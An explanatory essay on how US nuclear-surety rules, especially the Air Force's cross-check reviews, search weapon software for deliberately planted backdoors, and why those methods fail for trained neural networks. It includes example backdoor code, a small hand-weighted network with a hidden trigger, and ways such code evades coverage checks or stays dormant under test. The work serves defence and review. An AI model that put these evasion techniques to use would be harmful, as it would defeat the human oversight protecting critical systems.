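# Ruling out hidden sabotage in nuclear weapon software and in trained neural networks

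## What it takes to show that a hidden function is absent

A hidden function is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a system and conceals from its owner and reviewers. In nuclear weapon software, it could help arm or launch a weapon without an authorised order. Before the software enters service, reviewers therefore have to show that it does its job and that nobody has built anything else into it. Ordinary engineering practice is good at the first task but rather poor at the second.

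The problem has grown with the amount of software in the weapons. Older American designs used analog signals and mechanical switches for most operations. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives two reasons for the move to software: bombers such as the B-2 now exchange commands with their weapons over digital links, and engineers can correct a processor's program by changing a few lines, while the same correction to a custom chip may take months. A neural network would add a further difficulty because its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure sets from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand.

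### The American standard

US officials use the word "surety" for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and never otherwise. Four standards put this into practice. As given in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the standard that matters most for sabotage requires measures to prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority".

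The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the official Deborah Rosenblum in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Department of Defense's press release on the 2024 text. In the revision, another of the four standards now covers unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". Revised standards take effect only once the military services have rewritten their own rules, but this delay does not matter for deliberate launch, where the old and new wordings are nearly identical.

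The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that the word implies no absolute assurance. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which governs the agency that designs and builds the warheads, also states that nobody can guarantee absolute prevention. The order sets numerical limits for accidents. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. The public text of the order gives no probability for deliberate unauthorized use. This is probably right, because engineers can estimate how often lightning strikes or fuel burns, but nobody has a frequency for a saboteur who has studied the tests and picked a case they leave out.

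### Positive and negative requirements

Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed software tools for nuclear safety reviews, uses a missile to illustrate why absence is hard to show. A positive requirement is that the missile launches when it receives valid authorization codes, and a negative requirement is that it cannot launch without them. Testers can check the positive requirement by supplying valid codes on a test rig and watching for the launch signal. To check the negative requirement, they would have to try every other input in every state the system could be in and confirm that no launch signal appears. The company notes that engineers conventionally call such requirements untestable.

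The positive requirement also covers many cases, since there are many valid codes. But the testers know which cases those are, and an honest mistake in handling codes tends to show up in many of them. The negative requirement covers all the inputs that nobody had a reason to think about, and each passing test rules out a problem with only one of them.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who tests the circuit without examining its internals can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. In the best-known statement of this point, from his earlier paper *Structured programming*, Dijkstra wrote that tests can be used to show the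 presence of bugs "but never to show their ...".

### One bad value among 2^64

Suppose a program checks launch codes, each of them 64 binary digits long, and somebody has added a line to it:

```
function accept(code):
    if code == 0x5D1E93A7C40B286F:
        return true
    return matches_current_code(code)
```

The program behaves correctly for every value except the constant on the second line, which it accepts whatever the current code is. A 64-bit input has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 quintillion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A tester who tries random values at that speed for a year has roughly one chance in 585 of finding the constant.

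A thousand such machines would finish the search in seven months, so a government with enough money and time could search all 64-bit values. But the saboteur can use a longer value. Epifanovskaya gives the example of a small program with four 32-bit inputs, which has 2^128 possible input combinations. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take 10^28 years.

A competent reader of the same program will see the comparison with a fixed number on the second line and immediately ask why it is there, without having tried a single code. Dijkstra also proposed relying on the program's text. He argued that because sampling cannot establish that a program is correct, a convincing argument for correctness has to rest on the text.

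In black-box inspection, the inspector judges a system only by its answers to chosen inputs. In white-box inspection, the inspector has the full code or the full set of weights and can also run the system. The example makes white-box inspection look easier than it is, because a real saboteur would disguise the comparison, and no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether some input will reach a given line. Still, the program text is finite, so an inspector can read all of it.

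### Faults, plants and by-products

A backdoor is a function that stays dormant until a particular input, or a feature of an input, activates it. That input or feature is called the trigger. In the code checker, the constant is the trigger. A trigger doesn't have to be a message that someone sends. According to Epifanovskaya, WannaCry, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017, checked whether an unregistered internet address appeared to exist. Simulated machines used to analyze malware would report that it did, and the program would then do nothing. She fears that malicious code in a weapon could evade testing in a similar way. The United States flies test versions of its bombs and warheads with measuring instruments in place of the nuclear explosive. This requires different wiring, and malicious code could check for the difference and stay dormant whenever it was present.

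A backdoor differs from an accidental fault mainly in that someone knows about it. If a programmer's mistake made the code checker accept one wrong value out of 2^64, almost certainly nobody would ever enter that value. Ordinary testing relies on such rare faults being unlikely to matter. If a million randomly chosen inputs all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would fail, which may be good enough for accidents. But that result offers little assurance against someone who planted the bad value and can enter it whenever they choose.

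Neural networks can also misbehave in ways that nobody planned and that no coding error explains. Engineers might train a network to recognize aircraft from photographs that mostly show them against blue sky, and get a network that responds to blue sky. Such behaviour may be dangerous, and it can look much like a planted function to someone studying the finished network, but no one chose it or is waiting to trigger it. Officials have reason to worry about unintended flaws as well as planted ones, and the Department of Energy defines "system assurance" as justified confidence that a system has no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether or not somebody inserted them intentionally. The subject here is the planted function. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) separately requires an assessment of whether anyone has subverted weapon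 systems, their components or their codes.

### How source code becomes object code

Programmers write the code checker as source code, which a processor cannot run directly. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into object code, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. The compiler splits the text into names, numbers and symbols, uses the grammar of the language to work out which operations belong together, picks instructions for each operation, and usually rearranges the instructions so they run faster.

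On a common desktop processor, the suspicious line might compile to three instructions. The first copies the constant into a register, a small store inside the processor. The second compares the register with the incoming code. The third jumps to a different part of the program depending on the result. Compilation removes the programmer's comments and most of the names, but it keeps the constant and the comparison. An analyst can find both with a disassembler, a tool that prints object code as readable instructions. The work is slow, but the object code still carries out the rule in steps that a person can follow.

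The weapon runs the object code, so finding nothing wrong in the source code is evidence about the weapon only to the extent that the two are known to match. For this reason, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) has reviewers recompile the source themselves and compare the result with the delivered program bit for bit. The department also counts parameter and data files as software if they affect what a weapon system does. By that definition, a file of neural network weights would also count.

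### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a fixed offset, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. Training usually begins with random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's answer with the desired one, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

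w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples. An engineer can read every line of the training program and still not know what the finished network will do, because the lines describe how to adjust the numbers, but the direction of each adjustment depends on the examples. A saboteur can slip their own examples into the training data or alter the finished weights directly.

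A network of three units is enough to show what becomes of a rule. Let A and B be two consent keys and S a service switch, each of them 1 when on and 0 when off. The honest rule is that the system gives consent if both keys are on, and that the service switch makes no difference. The sabotaged version also gives consent when both keys are off and the service switch is on. In source code the exception would be a visible clause. Here is a network that computes the sabotaged rule, with weights chosen by hand to keep the sums easy:

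t = A + B + 2S

h₁ = max(0, t − 1), h₂ = max(0, t − 2), h₃ = max(0, t − 3)

consent = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃

| Keys on | Service switch | t | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| one | off | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| both | off | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| none | on | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 (backdoor) |
| one | on | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| both | on | 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

No single unit in this network implements the backdoor. The units output 1, 0 and 0 when both keys are on and the switch is off, and they output the same values when the keys are off and the switch is on, so their outputs don't distinguish the authorized command from the unauthorized one. A reviewer also can't remove the backdoor by setting a single weight or offset to zero, because every such change either leaves the backdoor working or stops an authorized command.

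A weight on the service switch does not prove that a network has a hidden function. The switch should have no influence on the answer, but a network with no hidden function can have such a weight too. If we change the sum to t = A + B + 3S, add a fourth unit h₄ = max(0, t − 4), and let consent be h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, the switch feeds every unit with a larger weight than before but never changes the answer.

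With three switches there are only eight possible inputs, so a tester could try them all and a reader could work out the rule on paper. Both methods quickly become impractical as networks grow. There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, a number almost 1,900 digits long. A network that reads such images may have millions of weights, written as long decimals.

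### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Official rules specify what reviewers must look for and who may review the code, but they can't show that reviewers would find it, or even that reviews follow the rules. Analytic Design Laboratories, which had tools to sell, reported that reviews had once covered the whole program, but that tight budgets had limited them to the latest changes and their effects on older code. It said reviewers had missed problems as a result.

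Incidents are better evidence about practice. One real case proves that an attack can work, and the record often shows how somebody caught it. But the record can't show how often attacks succeed, because it omits undetected sabotage.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which testing cannot. In model checking, engineers describe the software and its safety conditions in mathematical language, and a tool searches the description for any sequence of steps that breaks a condition. The result applies to the real system only to the extent that the description matches it. Other proofs show that a certain kind of inspector cannot detect a hidden function. These also depend on stated assumptions, which deserve as much attention as the conclusion.

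Researchers use experiments to measure detection rates, which incidents don't provide. They plant a hidden function themselves, so they know the right answer, and count how often reviewers or detection tools find it. The resulting rate applies only to those reviewers or tools and that style of sabotage. Even a method that catches every backdoor in a published collection has not been tested against a saboteur who has studied that collection.

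Another approach is to assume that a component has been sabotaged and nobody will ever find out, then work out from the system's design how much harm it could do. Modern American warheads contain a switch, the intent stronglink, that operates only when it receives one pattern of long and short pulses. A person has to enter that pattern, and the weapon does not store it, so malicious code inside the weapon would have nowhere to copy it from, even if no reviewer had noticed the code.

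## How US Air Force rules search nuclear software for sabotage

The US Air Force publishes its rules for nuclear weapon software in a manual, DAFMAN 91-119, which dates from March 2020 and was last changed in August 2022. Most of the manual deals with mistakes, but one kind of review in it, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, also looks for sabotage. According to the Department of the Air Force, other forms of software evaluation assume that any flaws are unintentional. Under an earlier definition of the cross-check, in *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, reviewers look for unintended functions, but the definition doesn't mention malice.

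The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) requires units to use only certified items, including software, in nuclear operations. The Air Force Safety Center, which publishes the manual, certifies that a design is safe and decides which programs need a cross-check.

### From a person's action to the weapon

A critical signal is an action or message that helps ready, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. Each one starts with an authorized person's action, which the manual calls human intent, and ends with a change in the weapon system. Examples include entering an authorization code, consenting to prearm the weapon (the first reversible step towards using it), arming it, igniting a missile's motors, dropping a bomb from an aircraft, and the check that the target location is right before the fuze can work. The safing command, which puts the weapon into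 a state in which it cannot detonate, is also a critical signal.

Software can therefore do harm either by creating or passing on a critical signal that no authorized person asked for, or by blocking a safing command. For example, a hidden function that ignored a crew's attempt to withdraw consent would not launch a weapon by itself, but it would take away the crew's means of stopping a launch.

Each weapon system's program office, the Air Force team that manages the system, must trace every critical signal from the person to the weapon. Its analysis must list every component along the way, how each could affect the signal, and what protects the signal from them. A component "impacts" a signal if it was designed with the ability to interpret the signal. It also impacts the signal if it could alter it in a way that wrongly activates the weapon or stops the system from returning to a safe state,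 unless the receiver can verify what arrives.

Suppose a crew member on a bomber turns a consent switch. One program reads the switch and creates an encrypted prearm message. A second program converts the message into the format of another data link. A third decrypts it, checks it and passes it to the weapon. The first and third programs impact the signal, but the converter does not, because it cannot read the message or change it into a different valid one. The manual gives a converter like this as an example.

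### Which programs get the cross-check

The guidelines call for a cross-check of any program that initiates, impacts or validates a critical signal, so the first and third programs on the bomber would get one, but the converter would not. If the converter was written specifically for this weapon system, it would get a lighter review, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation. As with the cross-check, a separate organization does this review, but it only checks whether the software meets the safety requirements and does not look for malice.

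The cross-check also covers any program that shares unprotected memory with one of these. A program that only draws a map would need the cross-check if it could overwrite the prearm message. A program that is moved to a different processor or built with different tools needs another cross-check focused on the effects of the change.

Some plausible uses of neural networks would narrowly avoid a cross-check. A system that guards a weapon gets a cross-check if it works without people, but only the lighter review if it works alongside them. A network that helps guards watch camera feeds would therefore go into service without a search for sabotage. The program office could skip even the lighter review for a network that estimates position from images of the ground, if the weapon system combined that estimate with one from an independent source, such as motion sensors, and the office recorded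 its reasons. The software that combines the two estimates would most likely get a cross-check.

This makes sense for accidents, since two different kinds of sensor rarely fail in the same way at once. If a saboteur controls one of them, protection depends entirely on the program that combines their outputs. Aircraft mission planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, on the grounds that human intent begins when the operator enters the target. The trace would therefore not cover a hidden function that led the operator to choose the wrong target.

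### Looking for what someone has hidden

Reviewers doing a cross-check must write their own requirements and procedures that "actively seek out sabotage". They may see the developer's procedures for finding sabotage only after writing their own. A reviewer who started from the developer's procedures would tend to look in the same places, and a saboteur on the development team would know where those were.

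For the same reason, reviewers may not share their methods or plans with the developer. Even when they report a fault, they should not reveal which procedure found it. If a fault looks like sabotage, they must report it directly to the Safety Center. The rules also keep the review team separate from the developer in management, money and technical work for the same reason.

The manual names testing, demonstration, inspection and analysis as possible methods. It does not list sabotage techniques or explain how to search for them, so the team must decide what to look for and how. This is defensible because a published list would help a saboteur avoid detection, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how good the search is.

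The reviewers must also verify that the system performs authorized functions when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". Tests alone cannot establish that last part, because it is a negative requirement. For ordinary code, a reviewer could find every instruction that sends a critical signal, trace every route to it, and confirm that each route passes through an authorization check. Two other rules reduce the number of places a reviewer has to look. The lowest-level routines that send critical signals must do nothing else, and they must themselves check the state of the system before they act.

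The department considers running software more likely than inspecting it to reveal anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. That is probably true for mistakes, but probably not for a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger, because the trigger is meant to be something that tests will not include.

Tests can still make a saboteur's job harder if they resemble real use. The rules require the final review to run on hardware equivalent to the production hardware, or on a demonstrably equivalent simulation, and routine tests to use data that represent real operations. Epifanovskaya worried that malicious code might recognize a test and stay dormant. The more closely a test resembles a mission, the fewer differences such code can detect.

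The review team must protect its own process against sabotage, because a saboteur who could alter its tools or results would not need to hide sabotage in the weapon software very well. The lighter review requires only ordinary industry security for its process. The team must keep source code, tools and procedures in a system that records every change in a way nobody can forge or later deny. It should also get its compilers and other tools from the original suppliers, so that a tampered copy on the developer's machines doesn't reach the reviewers.

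Finally, the reviewers should do an independent rebuild, in which they compile the reviewed source code themselves and compare the object code with the delivered program bit for bit, using a disassembler where necessary. The two versions will differ if someone changed the program on the developer's build machine after the source passed review. They will match if the hidden function is in the source code, because both contain it, or if the same sabotaged compiler produced both.

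The manual requires the other three steps ("shall") but only recommends this comparison ("should"). That is an odd choice, because the comparison gives a more definite result than any of the other steps. A separate, mandatory rule allows units to field only certified versions of the software, and the department suggests a bit-for-bit comparison as one way to show compliance. But comparing the fielded program with the certified one does not show that either was built from the reviewed source.

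### Coding rules that leave fewer hiding places

Reviewers can only find a suspicious line if they can read the program. The manual therefore requires them to evaluate the source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit even when another program generated it. Design documents can help but cannot be the only basis for the evaluation.

The rule on generated code matters more now that AI systems write so much software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Department of Defense instruction that took effect in September 2026 classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, and developers must keep a record of the models and significant datasets they used. These rules suit AI-written source code, which a person can read before it goes into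 a program, but they don't help anyone read the weights of a network.

The rules make an exception for real-time operating systems, which schedule other programs under strict time limits. Developers do not have to analyze the source code of such a system if it meets certain conditions, including at least five years on the commercial market and regular corrections by the manufacturer. Long commercial use is decent evidence against accidental faults but much weaker evidence against a backdoor, because other customers would never have triggered it.

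Another rule bans unused code, and the department's preferred way of checking for it is statement coverage. A tool records which statements run during the tests, and the developer has to remove or account for any that never do. In the code checker described earlier, the "return true" under the saboteur's comparison has a line to itself. A coverage tool would show after a few tests that this line had never run, and a reviewer could then ask what it was for. A more careful saboteur could put the same exception into a single statement:

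```
return matches_current_code(code) or code == 0x5D1E93A7C40B286F
```

One test now gives complete statement coverage, so the coverage report lists nothing to investigate. A stricter tool, which checks whether each part of a condition has been both true and false, would still flag the saboteur's comparison. The department calls statement coverage conclusive evidence that software contains no unused code. That may be right, but the saboteur's comparison counts as used because it runs whenever the check against the valid code fails.

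The rule also exempts code that developers cannot test, such as some error handling, as long as they document it, and a saboteur might well prefer to put malicious code there.

Three more rules limit what a program can conceal or change later:

- A program must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another program. Otherwise it could pass the review in a harmless form and rewrite itself afterwards.
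- Compilation should be reproducible, and the program must occupy the same places in memory each time it runs. The manual rules out just-in-time compilation, in which the computer produces object code while the program is running, because the result can vary from one run to the next. An independent rebuild would be of little use if two honest builds differed.
- Neither source code nor configuration files may contain the pattern for prearming the weapon in a directly usable form. Software may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts, and it must overwrite the pattern after sending it. This supports the protection that the intent stronglink provides, though "directly usable" leaves open what reviewers should do about a pattern that someone has split up or scrambled.

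### The same rules applied to a trained network

The manual does not mention machine learning and, as far as the public record shows, predates any plan to put a neural network on the path of a critical signal. Its closest wording extends the rules to the product of "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". This clearly covers a compiler and would also cover a tool that converts a finished network into instructions for a particular chip.

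The manual's rules on translation do not naturally cover training. A reviewer can compare a translation with its source text, which states what the result should do. Training starts from examples and a procedure for adjusting numbers, and neither states the rule that the finished network follows. The weights still fall under the manual as data files, but most of its rules have little effect on them.

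Statement coverage shows this most clearly. The core of a program that runs a network can be very short:

```
for each unit:
    total = offset
    for each input to the unit:
        total = total + weight * input
    output = max(0, total)
```

A network with millions of weights runs the same lines of code as a network with nine, only more often. In the three-unit network described earlier, which has a backdoor on the service switch, one authorized command with both keys on and the switch off runs every line. If the compiler turns "max" into a branch that treats positive and negative totals differently, the same command takes both sides, because the first unit outputs 1 and the other two output 0.

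The backdoor depends on the weight of 2 that each of the three units gives to the switch. If those weights were 0, the program would compute the honest rule with exactly the same instructions, so the coverage report would be identical for the honest and sabotaged networks. Recording which units are active, instead of which lines run, would not help here either, because the units give the same outputs for the backdoor as for the authorized command.

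| Rule and paragraph | Ordinary code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible source (4.4.3.1) | Reviewers can follow the program's rules | Reviewers can read the program that runs the network, but not a rule in its weights |
| No unused code (8.15.1) | Coverage can expose a line that tests never reach | One input can run every line |
| No self-modifying code (8.4) | The instructions stay as reviewers saw them | Fixed weights comply, but so could a network that keeps learning, since only its numbers change |
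| Reproducible compilation (9.2) | The same source gives the same object code | This holds for the surrounding program, but a second training run may give other weights |
| No usable prearm pattern (8.11.7) | Reviewers can search the files for it | A network could output the pattern without storing its digits anywhere |
| Only authorized functions (4.6.4) | Reviewers can trace the routes to a critical signal | Every answer takes the same route through the arithmetic |
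| Bit-for-bit comparison (4.6.2) | A match ties the delivered program to the reviewed source | A match shows that the weights are the reviewed ones, but not what they do |

Some of these rules do protect against sabotage. A bit-for-bit comparison would reveal if an attacker had replaced the weights after the review. The rule on fielding only certified software would exclude a network that kept learning in service, since it would soon differ from its certified version, though the rule on self-modifying code might not exclude it. Neither protection applies to sabotage during training, because reviewers would then examine and certify weights that were already sabotaged.

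Repeating a neural network's training is harder for a reviewer than recompiling source code. Training usually begins with random weights and takes the examples in a random order, and processors working in parallel may round their sums differently from one run to the next. Even an exact repetition would only show that the weights came from the stated examples and procedure. If the saboteur had planted the backdoor in the examples, the second network would have it too.

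With a neural network, reviewers could still carry out their duty to write their own procedures for finding sabotage. They could test the network with unusual inputs, examine its training data, or try published tools for finding backdoors. But they have no equivalent of following every route back from a critical signal. The manual doesn't explicitly ban neural networks, but a strict reading would therefore exclude any network too large to check exhaustively from the programs that need a cross-check. Even under that reading, the Air Force could allow such a network by approving a deviation from its requirements.

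### The 2025 rewrite

The Air Force began rewriting the manual in June 2025. More than 80 specialists from the service, other government bodies and industry met for three days, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. A U.S. Air Force photograph caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, places the session at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on June 4 and gives the expected publication date as later in 2025.

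The new version does not appear to have come out. In July 2026 the official address for the manual still held the 2022 text. Notices from that spring do not show whether the manual had been replaced. In March the Air Force asked companies about options for reviewing the software of Sentinel, its new intercontinental missile, in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)* (2026). The notice cites the manual by number, without a date, to define the cross-check, and a rewritten manual could well keep the same number.

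People outside the process can't yet know whether the new text will cover machine learning. Segura says it is meant to keep up with emerging technology, cyber requirements and changing Department of Defense standards, while giving weapon programs more flexibility. "Emerging technology" could include neural networks, but Segura does not mention them. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), the short policy directive above the manual, does not mention them either. The service reissued it in January 2026, mainly to update its references and format.

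More flexibility could help or harm the search for sabotage, depending on which rules are relaxed. Letting developers choose their working methods would probably do little harm. But relaxing the rule that source code must be intelligible, to admit components nobody can read, would remove one of the main things reviewers of ordinary code rely on.

### What the public cannot see

The Air Force intends to use these rules on new weapons. Besides the notice about Sentinel's software, it issued one in April 2026 about the missile's programmable chips (Department of Defense, 2026). It also issued a third, *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA) for ASIC* (Department of Defense, 2026), about the missile's custom chips. The manual treats the designs of both kinds of chip much like software. For custom chips, reviewers must show that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the design code,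 which guards against someone adding circuits at the factory.

The notices show that the Air Force was looking into who could do this work. There is no public count of how often earlier cross-checks have found actual or suspected sabotage. Review teams send their reports to the Safety Center. Under the Department of Defense's surety program, officials also prepare annual reports on surety and certification for the President or Congress when directed to, but these reports do not provide a public count of cross-checks or suspected sabotage. A published count of zero would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could mean either that nobody had attempted sabotage or that reviewers had missed it.

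It is also unclear whether the Safety Center knows how good the reviewers are. The manual explains how to prove compliance with most requirements. For the search for sabotage, the proof is an analysis of the team's report, which should show that the team developed its own procedures and should give the results. This can establish that the team searched and wrote down what it did, but not that it would have found a well-hidden function. No rule in the manual requires anyone to test the team by planting one.

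## Insiders who write the code, and the separation of duties

The cross-check exists because the saboteur may be one of the people who wrote the software. An insider already has access, knows how the tests work, and can present a hidden function as ordinary work. Two American criminal cases illustrate this, though neither involved a nuclear weapon.

### What two programmers planted

Michael Lauffenburger was a programmer in the space division of General Dynamics, a defense contractor. In March 1991, four days before he resigned, he put a program named "Cleanup" on a company mainframe. Federal officials said Cleanup would have destroyed a database of parts for the Atlas space rocket, deleted a set of administrative programs, and finally deleted itself, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Programmer Held in Alleged Sabotage Plot*. He had set it to run at 6 p.m. on May 24, the Friday before a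 holiday weekend. Investigators thought he wanted the company to rehire him as a well-paid consultant to repair the damage. He pleaded guilty to one count of attempted computer tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991).

Programmers call this a logic bomb, a hidden function triggered by a date or an event. Because it was set to run on May 24, nobody using the system before then would have noticed anything wrong. In April another programmer found it by chance, and security staff disarmed it.

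A reviewer would not have needed much skill to see the problem, because the program contained instructions to destroy a database the company was still using and then delete itself. But someone had to open the program first, and in a list of files the name "Cleanup" looks like routine maintenance. If it had run, the company would have lost the database and had no program to examine.

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for Eaton, an industrial company, from 2007. A reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to Eaton's systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, by August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers by starting new tasks without ending the old ones. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the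 company disabled his account. On September 9 Eaton told him to hand in his laptop, and the kill switch activated, affecting thousands of users around the world.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and his lawyer then said they would appeal. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the kill switch, because Lu's account was enabled whenever anyone ran them. It was obvious in the source code, where Lu had named the function "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. Any colleague who read this would have asked why a company-wide system depended on one developer's employment.

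No colleague seems to have had the chance to review the malicious code, which ran on a server that only Lu could access, according to a court filing cited in PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*. Eaton's engineers found code there because they were looking for the cause of the crashes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. The crash described in the indictment happened on or about August 4, and the kill switch still worked five weeks later. Finding the code that caused the crashes evidently did not lead the company to remove the kill switch in time.

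Court cases include only the insiders who were caught, so they make saboteurs look more careless than they are. Suppose 100 programmers plant hidden functions, half of them careless and half careful, and their employers catch 90% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. The court records will then include 45 careless saboteurs and one careful one. Anyone who relied on those records would conclude that saboteurs nearly always make foolish mistakes, such as naming a function after themselves.

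Lauffenburger and Lu also wanted their code to cause damage that everyone would notice. A function for launching a weapon without authorization would do nothing until someone triggered it, so engineers would have no crash to investigate. They would find it only through deliberate review or luck. Luck has played a part in more sophisticated cases too, including the discovery of the xz backdoor in 2024.

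### A second person who can see the mistake

The US Air Force's main protection against a lone insider is the two-person concept. Under its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or a certified critical component if they could tamper with it. Areas where this rule applies are called no-lone zones. The service replaced that instruction with *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which keeps the two-person concept.

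Under the 2013 text, both members of a team had to know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so having a second person in the room was not enough. It was a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper, even if that person did nothing. By this standard, Eaton committed a violation when it gave one developer sole access to a server, regardless of what he then put on it.

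The rules for seals divide the work in a similar way. Seals show whether someone has opened a component or moved a switch. Two-person teams install them, and people who do not install them must store and count the spares. Otherwise an insider could break a seal, tamper with the component and fit a new one.

Team members also need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people before they work with nuclear weapons and monitors them while they do. Initial screening would probably not have stopped Lu, who had worked for Eaton for about ten years before the reorganization. Continued monitoring would have had a better chance, since managers knew they had just taken away some of his duties. But monitoring depends on supervisors noticing a grievance, and a saboteur who has a political motive or is paid from abroad may not show one.

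### Separate companies for writing and reviewing

The 2013 instruction covered Air Force units that operate, maintain, guard or move nuclear weapons. Its scope statement did not mention the companies that write the software. For them, the software manual described in the previous section relies on a second organization instead of a second person.

The developer and the cross-check team cannot belong to the same company or government organization. If both are in government, their chains of command must not meet below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A manager in charge of the developers therefore can't tell the reviewers to hurry or drop a question. However, the same program office chooses both organizations and is also responsible for delivering the weapon. To counter this, the Department of the Air Force requires the Safety Center to approve the choice of reviewers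 and recommends that the center check their independence at least once a year.

Under paragraph 4.6.5.2, the department also bars the developer from taking on a former reviewer for three years or one software release cycle, whichever is longer, after that person last worked for the review team. A former reviewer would know which procedures the team was likely to use on the next version. Every reviewer must sign a nondisclosure agreement for the same reason, but the agreement only deters people who expect to be caught breaking it.

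This rule has gaps. The developer's parent company may still employ the former reviewer on a different program, so a reviewer who hopes for a job there has some reason to be lenient. The rule also doesn't cover developers who join the review team, so someone who planted a function and then switched teams could end up clearing their own work. The program office's general duty to keep the teams independent might prevent this, but an explicit ban would be safer.

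The reporting rules allow for the possibility that a manager is involved. Reviewers normally send their fault reports to the program office, which then notifies the developer. Paragraph 5.2.2 sends reports of suspected sabotage straight to the Safety Center, so they don't depend on the program office alone. At General Dynamics, the discovery reached the authorities because the programmer's supervisors were honest and passed it on.

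However, the manual also advises reviewers to give the program office all their fault reports, with no exception for suspected sabotage. The direct route ensures that the Safety Center learns of the suspicion, but a saboteur with friends in the program office could learn of it too.

Routine updates get less protection. A change to some other program may force the developer to rebuild nuclear-critical software whose source code has not changed. If the tools are also unchanged, the guidelines call for regression testing, which repeats selected tests to check that nothing broke. The developer may run these tests itself, and it also supplies the evidence that the rebuilt program matches the certified one, so an insider who controlled the build machine could take advantage. The Safety Center can demand a full cross-check, but it would be cheaper to have someone outside the developer's company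 compare the two files.

### Planning the attack first

Cross-check reviewers examine particular programs. In an unauthorized launch analysis, analysts ask how people could defeat the safeguards of the whole weapon system.

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) defines an unauthorized launch as the deliberate launch or release of a nuclear missile or bomb before an emergency war order is carried out. Analysts examine the whole system, including the launch platform, control equipment and support systems, for human actions that could weaken the safeguards. They judge how likely an unauthorized launch is and give the results to the group that studies the weapon's safety, which can recommend changes to the design or operating procedures. The analysts normally start as soon as there is enough design data, and they update the analysis when the system changes.

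The same manual describes a separate analysis for accidental launches, which usually relies on fault trees or probabilities. In a fault tree, engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An analysis of deliberate launch may be purely qualitative. This makes sense because a saboteur can make two unlikely events happen together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would then understate the risk.

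This approach would have been useful at Eaton, where anyone who had asked what a resentful developer could do with sole control of a server would have spotted the danger without reading any code. For a weapon, it would show which jobs give one person too much power, and where a second person or an independent switch would help most. However, analysts can only assess attacks they think of.

An attacker could use a good analysis as instructions, so the 1996 manual limits the reports to people who need to know. The US Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993) went further by limiting the later assignments of anyone who had seen the reports or their data. The Air Force still does this work. Under its *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), analysts look for vulnerabilities in weapons already in service and for countermeasures as threats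 change.

### Insiders in the warhead complex

Nuclear weapon software that the Department of Energy produces and qualifies for its own equipment does not need Air Force design certification, as long as the operating and development environments stay the same. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the warheads, is largely responsible for protecting that software against insiders.

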